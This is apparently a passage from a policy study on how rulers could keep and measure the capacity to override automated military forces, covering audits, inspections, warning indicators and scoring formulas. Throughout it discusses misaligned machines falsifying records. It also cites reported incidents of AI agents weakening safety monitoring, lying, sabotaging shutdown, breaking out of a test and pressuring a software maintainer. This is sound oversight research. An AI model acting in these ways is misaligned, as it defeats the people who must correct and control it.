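Lists of reservists and instructors have the same weakness as payrolls, so a leader who relies on reports also knows little about reconstitution time. Drill results pass through several officers who all want them to look better. Reports on command usually show which unit answers to whom but omit the relays and software the units share. Infrastructure is somewhat easier to track through reports, because nobody can make up a power station, although they can falsify how much fuel it has.

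### When the machines compile the reports

Automation could remove much of this fraud. Software that compared door-sensor records with the payroll could expose 2,000 absent guards in an afternoon, without relying on people who may be taking a share of the guards' pay. In normal times, the ruler might get a much more accurate headcount than al-Abadi had.

But if one misaligned system compiled the payroll, the fuel accounts and the camera footage, it could falsify them all so that they agreed. The Iraqi officers each lied separately, and their lies did not match other evidence, such as the number of people in the barracks. Auditors find fraud through such mismatches. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases and that one agent had falsely denied it, according to ABC News.

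An ordinary fault could also mislead the ruler. If the software counts a guard as present whenever his account is logged in, and he goes home without logging out, the records will show him on duty all weekend, whereas a human sergeant would have noticed that he was gone.

A report of "all normal" is evidence of loyalty only if disloyal machines would be less likely to send it. A ruler whose automated forces report on themselves therefore needs some information that does not pass through them.

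### Checks that bypass the automated system

The simplest check is a *muster*, in which soldiers assemble and someone counts them. A random sample is enough. Suppose auditors roll dice, rather than use a computer, to pick 100 names from a payroll of 5,000, and 60 of those people appear in person. Then 60% of the force is probably real, give or take 10 percentage points.

Commanders have long cheated at troop inspections. In seventeenth-century France, captains hired stand-ins, called *passe-volants*, to fill the ranks. Auditors can make this harder by visiting many units in the same hour without notice. They can also ask each person to do part of the job, such as opening a circuit breaker by hand, which a stand-in probably couldn't do.

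Paper records help if people write them at the time without using the automated system. Suppose the machines burn 1 million litres of fuel a day and are supposed to hold ten days' worth. In a 30-day month, tanker drivers' receipts show 30 million litres delivered, and the system reports that the machines burned it all. But the gate clerks' notebooks record so few vehicle movements that the machines can't have burned more than 27 million, which leaves at least 3 million unaccounted for. After three such months, the machines could have nine extra days of fuel hidden, and the cut-off that should have taken 14 days would take 23, longer than the 20-day window. Nuclear plants use similar calculations to check for missing uranium.

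Auditors also need a reason to report what they find. An army's own inspectors may protect the army, so a leader could send a second team from a ministry that competes with the army for money. The second team must do its own count. Afghanistan's finance ministry had good reason to want a smaller wage bill, but by Payenda's account it worked from the commanders' numbers.

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many false names both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 names are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's names. If it also found about half of all the false names, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are still hidden. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some names are so well hidden that neither team was likely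 to find them.

A leader can get good information on most of the indicators by counting people, recalling a sample of reservists, measuring fuel tanks and sending observers to time drills. Independent command is harder to check, because finding out what two networks share may require a disruptive exercise. All of these checks need people, and a leader with 200 humans left may have no auditors to spare, so the leader's information could get worse as the danger grows.

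Officers know how many of their own people are present, whether their radios work and what happened in yesterday's drill. They know much less about other units, and may not know which relays carry their radio signals. They can tell which of their soldiers could train recruits, but not how many recruits the country could find. Much of what the leader needs to know is therefore spread among people who may fear punishment for reporting it.

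### What people outside can see

Foreign intelligence services can make a fair estimate of how much of a force's work humans still do, because soldiers leave traces that machines don't. A base with 3,000 soldiers needs beds, food deliveries, a laundry and a large car park. If robots replace them, satellite pictures may show an empty car park and a new row of charging stations. Soldiers who live in barracks but do nothing would mislead the observers.

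Intelligence services are best at watching infrastructure, because fuel tanks and power lines are large and don't move. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says these services probably already know where large AI data centres are. They may also learn from intercepted radio traffic whether a human guard force has its own communications network. They can see training camps, but not how many reservists would report if called up. They might see a fleet of robots stop during a drill without knowing who, if anyone, ordered it to.

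Domestic opponents can count the police and the robots on their own streets, and some will have relatives in the army or friends at the power station. They would probably notice if the local police academy closed. They are unlikely to know much about command networks or secret drills, and automated surveillance may make even counting patrols dangerous.

Journalists can piece together public information. The Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC have used obituaries and other public records to count Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by name, although the Russian government publishes no such list. Their count is a minimum and lags behind events. Journalists could similarly use graduation photographs, job advertisements and commercial satellite pictures to estimate roughly how much of a force is human, how many recruits it can train and where its depots are. They usually need a leak to learn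 about shared networks or failed drills, and the armed forces may deny what was leaked, as the Israeli army did with Lavender.

None of these outsiders can easily tell how far a weapon acts on its own. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by such drones. Both sides film the war constantly, but Ars Technica's report on the attack dates from June 2026, about two years after it happened. A Ukrainian drone maker supplied the detail that AI had identified the targets. In April 2024, the physicist and arms-control researcher Altmann (2024) wrote in *Verification Is Possible* that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, though early models might have been used in Libya and Ukraine.

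The same drone can also operate under different levels of human control on different missions, and photographs of it would not show the difference. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target, may wait for human approval on one mission and let its AI decide on another.

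Behaviour in battle gives some clues. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, and for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If 3,000 drones from a base with 200 operators attacked separate targets within one minute, each operator would have had about four seconds per attack, so human approval would have been at most a formality. But this evidence is available only once the machines are fighting.

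### Counting tanks and checking software

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 and now defunct, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Inspectors visited bases to check what governments had declared. These checks resembled those of nuclear arms control, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Under the Vienna Document, a looser agreement still valid in 2024, governments exchange data each year on each unit's location, chain of command and number of personnel, and may visit each other to check it.

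Much of this would be useful for judging override capacity. Personnel figures help estimate the human share, the lines of command give a first idea of which units are independent, and the document also covers plans to activate reserve units. Governments exchange photographs of each type of weapon and, for tanks, the gun calibre and vehicle weight. Inspectors can rely on such data because a tank's physical features don't change quickly.

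The access is limited, however. Under the Vienna Document, a state need not accept more than three inspections a year. If each covered one of the ruler's 50 key sites, inspectors would need almost 17 years to see them all. Governments can also ignore the rules when it matters most. In February 2022, Ukraine used the document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops gathering near its border. Russia did not give one, and invaded later that month.

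Altmann writes that a ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to inspect, because bomb bays and gun mounts are visible. But around 40 countries already had armed drones and would not give them up. Checking for autonomy would require reading the control software, which armed forces would consider far too intrusive. Even if inspectors found nothing, the owner could install a different version soon after they left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack on its own.

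Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking human control after each attack instead. Their scheme works in four steps:

1. When an operator orders an attack, a recorder saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record.
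3. A tamper-proof "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time of the order. It sends both to a second box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires. The order has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. Months later, they request some of the full records and check that they still produce the same hashes.

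Random checks could catch fairly rare violations. If 1% of attacks had no valid human order, inspecting 300 randomly chosen records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a drone that its owner never registered would have no glass box, so it would leave no record. Altmann says researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating, and the whole scheme needs development and testing.

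The scheme would show that a person started an attack, but not whether anyone could have stopped it. An operator who approved every target in four seconds would still pass. The full records might arrive up to a year later, long after a 20-day override window had ended, so they are better suited to tracking changes over several years. The same boxes could perhaps record drills, storing the times when each stop order was given and each machine halted. An inspector could then check the results without learning the unit's position on the day, though nobody seems to have proposed this.

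Another possibility is to build the check into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed for data centres might one day work in military systems. Devices that enforced rules would give much stronger guarantees than devices that only reported compliance, because the owner could switch off the reporting and break the rules at any moment. The paper adds that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated military effectively controls the country, so such devices could also help to keep the armed forces under civilian command. The people who set the rules in the chips would then be very powerful.

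Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose shared international standards for testing AI weapons, with each government testing its own. This protects military secrets, but it would also let a faction that wanted to hide a problem inspect itself. Their proposal also includes a voluntary group of states that could coordinate audits, which would help only if the faction joined.

Inspectors with real access could assess the human share and infrastructure well by counting people and visiting depots. They could see training schools and spare rifles, but would have to guess how many former soldiers would return. They could watch a drill, but the faction could choose an easy one. Few governments would let foreigners map their backup command networks, since the map would also show an enemy what to attack. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would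 find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from forbidden computing.

A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that none has ever taken place. By contrast, nuclear inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that its last successor, New START, expired in February 2026.

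### What governments agreed in Geneva

No international agreement requires inspections of human control over autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, an expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

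A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Russia reportedly objected to. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

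Governments appear to have spent little or no time on inspection. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), the expert group's draft, contains no outside verification. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily and requires each state to have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. It also says that states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time or can disable themselves, which is close to an override requirement, but nobody outside the state would check compliance.

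At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States suggested voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law, partly as a transparency measure. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France listed "verification measures" among the contents of the expert group's final report, but the software may have transcribed this incorrectly. Neither Jurist nor Løvold mentions inspections in reporting on the November conference.

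The wording of a future agreement will affect what anyone could inspect. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), an account from a campaign group that wants a ban, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The proposed wording would be hard to verify, because an inspector can time how long a weapon takes to shut down but can't measure an operator's good faith.

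AMC Insights (2026) finds that the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it. Governments may not yet see a rival's weak control over its automated forces as that kind of danger. They might even welcome it, until they considered that those forces could start a war that nobody in the rival's government had ordered. AMC Insights recommends that willing states write a treaty without the major powers, as they did with cluster munitions. This could set a standard, but would not give inspectors access to the largest automated forces.

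A more modest option is a *confidence-building measure*, which increases transparency without limiting any weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures are important partly because it may be too early for arms control on AI. For example, a government could invite foreign officers to watch its human guard operate for two days with the automated network switched off. The officers could see whether the radios worked, but would learn little about the weapons' software.

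### What AI suppliers can see

How much an AI company can see of its military customers' use depends mainly on where its model runs. If every request passes through the company's own servers, it could in principle see what users ask and how often. If the model runs on a government's classified network, the company may see little beyond billing information. If the model runs on a chip inside a drone, the company may see nothing after delivery until the customer asks for an update.

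Some models can be used without a supplier's involvement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT, a Chinese military system that developers have demonstrated for command and targeting. According to Reuters, Chinese researchers built it on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta said it had not authorised such use, but the system did not run on Meta's servers, where the company could have noticed it.

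In its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to Varella, the US military kept using the company's model, Claude, in its war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Claude was used in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The dispute shows that a supplier can learn what a military customer wants to do before anyone else does, because the customer has to ask for permission. When they disagree in public, everyone else learns it too. But the dispute was about what the contract allowed, and it did not reveal how much of the military's use Anthropic could see. The public learned of the Venezuelan operation from a newspaper. A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons is poor evidence of how a force behaves if the supplier can't detect violations.

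OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government penalised Anthropic. The contract, as Varella quotes it, rules out using the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore weaken this limit by relaxing its policy, without changing the contract. To notice a breach, OpenAI would have to know the current policy and how each weapon was operating.

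Cloud companies could see how much computing a force uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes linking their usage logs to verified customers, auditing large data centres and allowing surprise inspections. If a security ministry's computing use tripled in a month, this might be the first sign that software had taken over work from people, or it might reflect a new translation service. The logs would also not cover computing done on chips on board the machines.

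Companies that make the machines may know more about them than AI developers do. A robot manufacturer knows how many it has sold, which spare parts the customer orders and perhaps, if the robots report to its servers, how many stopped during a recent drill. It may also know whether the army and the police use the same control software. It knows much less about how many people the force still employs or how fast it could train more. A company that depends on the faction for most of its income has little reason to report bad news to anyone else.

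### Reasons to mislead in both directions

A faction may want to look less dependent on its machines than it is. Voters, allies and its own soldiers may be reassured to hear that a human decides, and a rival who knew that one network ran everything would know what to attack.

A faction may have reasons to seem more dependent on its automated forces than it is. Its ruler could discourage a mutiny by exaggerating how well the machines manage alone, so that soldiers think a strike would be pointless. A ruler who fears the machines could also hide human reserves from them, especially instructors. Foreign analysts who missed those reserves might then wrongly warn that the faction could no longer override its forces.

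Companies also have mixed motives. A drone maker may exaggerate its product's autonomy to attract buyers, then play it down once a ban looks likely. Outsiders therefore can't correct official figures by a fixed percentage. Admissions that hurt the speaker are usually more credible. If a junta boasts of its human guard but asks an ally to lend it 1,000 soldiers, the request is better evidence of the guard's strength.

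Accurately measuring a faction's capacity to override its machines can also put that capacity at risk. The faction needs a full list of depots, manual breakers and trained guards to plan an override, but the machines could use the same list to prevent one. Inspectors could reduce the risk by keeping their notes on paper and reporting only whether a site passed, though this would leave outsiders with less to check.

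To hide a human reserve from its automated forces, a faction would have to keep it off the payroll, the maps and the personnel database, pay its members in cash, and keep a list of them in a safe. The leader would then have to trust the few officers who kept the list, with no outside auditor to confirm that the people on it exist.

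## Can the indicators be combined into a warning that comes early enough?

Even with honest reports on every indicator, a leader still has to decide what they mean together, because they can conflict. For example, the number of soldiers may fall while drill results improve. Intelligence agencies have a method for combining such signs into a warning. It could give a faction years of notice if its people leave gradually, but little or none if a single decision ends its remaining ability to override its automated forces.

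### How indications and warning works

The method, called *indications and warning*, developed in the United States after the Second World War as a way to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts list the steps an opponent would probably take before attacking, such as moving fuel towards a border, then watch for those steps and plan in advance how to respond. Each step is an indicator. Evidence that the step is happening, such as a photograph of fuel trucks near the border, is an indication. Kritz (2024) largely credits the idea of threat indicators to Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who wrote *Anticipating Surprise*, a book on strategic warning.

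According to the intelligence scholar James Wirtz, the method warns that an opponent's posture has changed in a way that makes aggression more likely. It has fallen out of fashion because politicians and the public now expect to hear who will attack, where and when.

A faction's capacity to override its machines is a state of readiness, so a warning that a ruler can no longer stop them may be correct even if they never disobey. After five years without an incident, though, most people would call it a false alarm. If the ruler responds by rehiring mechanics, the danger may pass without anyone knowing whether the warning was needed. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures.

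### Warning levels for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied the method to AI in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: creating false beliefs by lying or leaving out key facts.
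- *Self-preservation*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorized resource acquisition*: obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training.
- *Drift*: gradually losing alignment during use.

They report evidence of all seven. For example, in a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

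The evidence then determines a warning level:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
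| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The February report took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent sets of incidents at Level 2. In one, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, another AI company. In another, an AI agent being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

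The think tank considered the British case the most concerning and found three indicators in it: unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Its table lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4, but it is unclear whether that alone is enough for a Level 4 rating. The think tank chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and had one indicator in common. Two careful analysts could therefore apply the table to the same facts and end up two levels apart.

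All seven indicators describe what AI systems do, while the indicators for a faction describe what people could still do about it. In the British case, the outcome depended on the person who could refuse the code, and none of the seven indicators would show whether such a person exists.

The Institute's scheme does consider human capacity at the top. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. But the February report warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is closer to what a faction needs to know, but this classification also starts from an incident. If the ruler's machines had never misbehaved, they would still be at Level 0 even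 when no soldiers were left.

A faction would need to track both its machines' behaviour and the human indicators, because bad behaviour makes an override more urgent and the human indicators show whether one is possible. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, a faction should check the human indicators, such as who controls its fuel depots, without waiting for its machines to misbehave.

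### The trouble with adding up scores

An obvious way to combine indicators is to score each one and add up the results. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, do this for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate human control on five dimensions, each from 0 to 1:

score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

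The dimensions cover how well a state understands the weapon, whether it can predict the weapon's targets and abort an attack, how much time it has to intervene, and whether anyone can review the weapon's actions afterwards. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, because the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the Red Cross both emphasise the ability to stop a system. The paper calls this weight a design choice and reports finding no published survey of experts that would justify a particular set of weights.

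Because the weights add up to 1, a weapon that nobody can stop still scores 0.70 if it is perfect on everything else. None of the eleven real cyber operations in the paper scored that high. The highest score was 0.66, for Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure.

The unstoppable weapon would fail the paper's main pass mark of 0.875, which applies if the likeliest civilian target has an 85% chance of being civilian. But the pass mark depends on that chance, π:

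pass mark = 0.7 × π + 0.28

At π = 0.6 the pass mark is 0.70, which a weapon with no override could reach. The paper illustrates how totals can mislead with a weapon that scores only 0.60 on override but is perfect otherwise, and so passes the main mark with 0.88. It therefore requires a separate minimum for each dimension, which for override is about 0.93. This solves the problem, but any weapon that meets all five minimums also reaches the pass mark, so the total no longer affects the decision.

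The override rating is also too generous for this purpose. A weapon gets the highest rating if a designated operator can always abort it, which is a test of recall. A ruler with 200 people and a reliable console could therefore get the highest rating without any way to stop machines that ignored the console.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for military AI agents, in which the overall score is the lowest of six measures. In a hypothetical mission, an enemy feeds false data to surveillance drones, and the measure of how closely the drones agree with their operator's assessment drops to 0.64. The other five measures stay at 0.85 or higher. The overall score is therefore 0.64, low enough to call for closer monitoring, whereas the average would be 0.87, in the normal range.

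Taking the lowest score makes sense when every condition has to hold, as it does within a single route. A cut-off fails if the crews never receive the order, however well they know the valves. But a faction needs only one route to work, so the Oak Ridge method described earlier is a better model:

override score = higher of (weakest condition for cut-off, weakest condition for defeat)

As before, the formula leaves out recall.

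### One faction over sixteen years

Suppose the ruler with 60,000 people and 40,000 machines stops hiring, 30% of the remaining people leave each year, and machines replace them. About 5,000 people are left after seven years and 200 after sixteen. The table shows the indicators at these three stages. The measurements and the scores in brackets, which run from 0 to 1, are all invented.

| Indicator | Start: 60,000 people | Year 7: 5,000 people | Year 16: 200 people |
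|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the force | 60% (0.8) | 5% (0.1) | 0.2% (0) |
| Human units able to work with the automated network off | 90% (0.9) | 60% (0.6) | 10% (0.1) |
| Time to reach 30,000 trained people | None (1.0) | 6 months (0.7) | 18 months (0.3) |
| Time to stop the machines by cutting off fuel | 8 days (0.9) | 14 days (0.7) | 104 days (0) |
| Stop orders obeyed in drills | 27 of 30 (0.9) | 30 of 30 (1.0) | 30 of 30 (1.0) |
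| **Average of the five scores** | **0.90** | **0.62** | **0.28** |
| **Override score** | **0.9** | **0.6** | **0** |

The training times come from the earlier growth model, which is optimistic. The 104-day figure is based on the assumption that by year 16 the machines store 20 days of fuel and control depots that replace 80% of what they use. In the override score, cut-off is scored as the lower of the command and fuel scores, and defeat as the lower of the command and human-share scores. Training time counts towards neither, because even six months is far longer than the 20-day window.

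The average never reaches zero, because the drill results improve as the ruler's real capacity to override the machines disappears. In year 16 the machines obey every order, but nobody could force them to if they refused.

The faction loses its capacity to override the machines between the last two columns. In year 8, the ruler lets the machines store 20 days of fuel instead of 10, perhaps to prepare for a siege. A cut-off now takes 24 days, which is too long. If nothing else has changed since year 7, the average drops from 0.62 to 0.48, while the override score drops from 0.6 to 0.1. Most of the roughly 3,500 people who still work for the ruler would not notice the loss.

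Hiring gives the earliest sign. The training schools are empty within the first year, when people still fill 42% of the roles. The human share falls next, and the time needed to rebuild the force grows as it falls. These signs come years before year 8, but they can't show when override will fail. The cut-off time can show this, but in this example a single decision moves it from safe to useless. A refused stop order would be the last sign, and it might never come.

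The override score follows only the best route, so it can miss the loss of another. If humans and machines fight equally well, the ruler's people lose their advantage in the first year, yet the score stays high because cut-off still works. A faction should therefore also report how many routes it has left. In the example, that number falls from two to one about seven years before it falls to zero. That is enough time to build a capable brigade from scratch, which takes two to three years.

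### When an alarm is probably wrong

Suppose that 2% of factions with automated forces have lost the capacity to override them. A test combining the indicators detects 90% of these cases, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other factions. These figures are invented too. Among 1,000 factions, 20 have lost the capacity and the test catches 18 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms among the other 980. An alarm is therefore right in 18 of 67 cases:

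(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of factions have lost the capacity to override their forces, and nobody knows the true share. If it were 20%, the same alarm would be right 82% of the time. An alarm is therefore more likely to be right for a faction that has already replaced most of its people.

If a second test of the same quality also sounded the alarm, it would raise the 27% to about 87%, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. The errors of two tests that rely on the same payroll would not be independent. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each monthly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a faction with no problem has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Officers may stop responding to alarms after a few false ones.

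An alarm that is right 27% of the time can justify minor steps that the ruler can undo. There are 49 false alarms for every 18 correct ones, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if the benefit of responding to a correct alarm is more than about 2.7 times the loss from responding to a false one. Counting the guards, measuring the fuel tanks and delaying the next delivery of machines would easily meet this standard, but shutting down the national grid probably would not.

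Attempting a cut-off would also be the wrong response. The alarm means that the ruler may be unable to stop the machines, not that the machines have done anything wrong. If the alarm is correct, the attempt would probably fail. The sensible response is to restore the missing capacity, for example by reducing fuel stocks, putting people back in the depots and reopening a training school. Misaligned machines might notice these steps and act before the ruler finished, which is a reason to start while several ways of stopping them still work.

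A faction should decide on its responses before any alarm sounds. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Sahoo attaches a response to each range of the score. Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal, between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must switch to a predefined safe behaviour. A faction might similarly run an audit after one alarm, halt further automation after a second independent alarm, and cut the machines off only if they also disobey.

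### What happens when the indicator becomes a target

An indicator tends to become unreliable once people are rewarded for meeting a target based on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an ally agrees to protect the ruler as long as people make up 30% of the force. The cheapest way to comply is to keep 30,000 people on the payroll and stop spending on their rifles, radios and training. If 80% of them can do their jobs without the machines at first but only 20% can five years later, the number who can falls from 24,000 to 6,000, while people still officially make up 30% of the force.

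Unlike ghost soldiers, these people exist and turn up, so they would pass a headcount. Only a practical test of a random sample would expose them. The gap between the headcount and the number who would pass the test is itself a useful indicator, because it widens when a faction starts trying to keep the headcount up instead of keeping its people capable.

Drills can deteriorate in the same way. If inspectors always visit the same ten depots, those ten will have well-oiled valves and the best crews. Choosing the depots at random on the morning of the drill makes it harder to prepare only the ones that will be inspected.

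Someone may also want to make the score look worse. Sahoo points out that an enemy could feed a system false data to lower its control score, so that the safety rules restrict the agents and weaken the force. A general planning a coup could fake signs that the police robots are disobeying, so that the ruler halts them on the night of the coup. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That could work inside a faction, but an ally can't hold a ruler to a threshold the ally doesn't know. The ruler and the ally could agree on the measures openly and keep secret only which units the auditors will visit.

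### Thresholds, trends and false comfort

A fixed threshold is easy to check and hard for the ruler's advisers to dispute. If a cut-off must take less than 20 days, one that takes 24 days breaks the rule. But a threshold gives no warning until a faction crosses it, and a faction under pressure to automate may settle just below the limit.

Trends can give earlier notice. Suppose a cut-off takes 14 days and the machines' growing fuel stocks add half a day each month. The six-day margin will be gone in 12 months. If it would take nine months to train enough depot crews and reduce the stocks, the ruler has to start within three months:

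time left to start = (limit − current value) ÷ monthly change − time needed for repairs

This calculation works only if the change is steady. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a distinction in the literature between *accumulative* loss of control, which builds up until something triggers it, and *decisive* loss of control, a quick and open takeover. Tracking trends is useful for the accumulative kind, but it would have missed the ruler's decision in year 8 to double the fuel stocks. A faction could guard against sudden changes like this by checking its override routes before it takes steps such as enlarging a fuel store, handing a depot to robots or installing software that lets drones work without a data link.

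A more basic objection is that any published threshold gives false comfort. The 20-day limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the override window. If the window is actually 12 days, a ruler who needs 14 has already lost the cut-off route, though the reports still show six days to spare. People may also treat the threshold as a target and reassure themselves that a force just inside it has official approval.

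Scores near a threshold are also unreliable. Nayak and colleagues designed an imaginary defensive system that passed their main test with 0.91. They then had three separate copies of an AI model score it from the same written criteria, and all three failed it, with scores between 0.80 and 0.82. The copies also failed all eleven real operations, as Nayak and colleagues had. The test was much more reliable at identifying poor control than at certifying good control.

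The pass mark is therefore a one-way test. A weapon that scores below it must be deficient in at least one dimension, but a weapon that scores above it may be deficient too. Thresholds for a faction could work the same way. An ally could insist that holding the ruler's 50 key sites takes at least 2,500 trained guards, without accepting that number as proof that the ruler could stop the machines.
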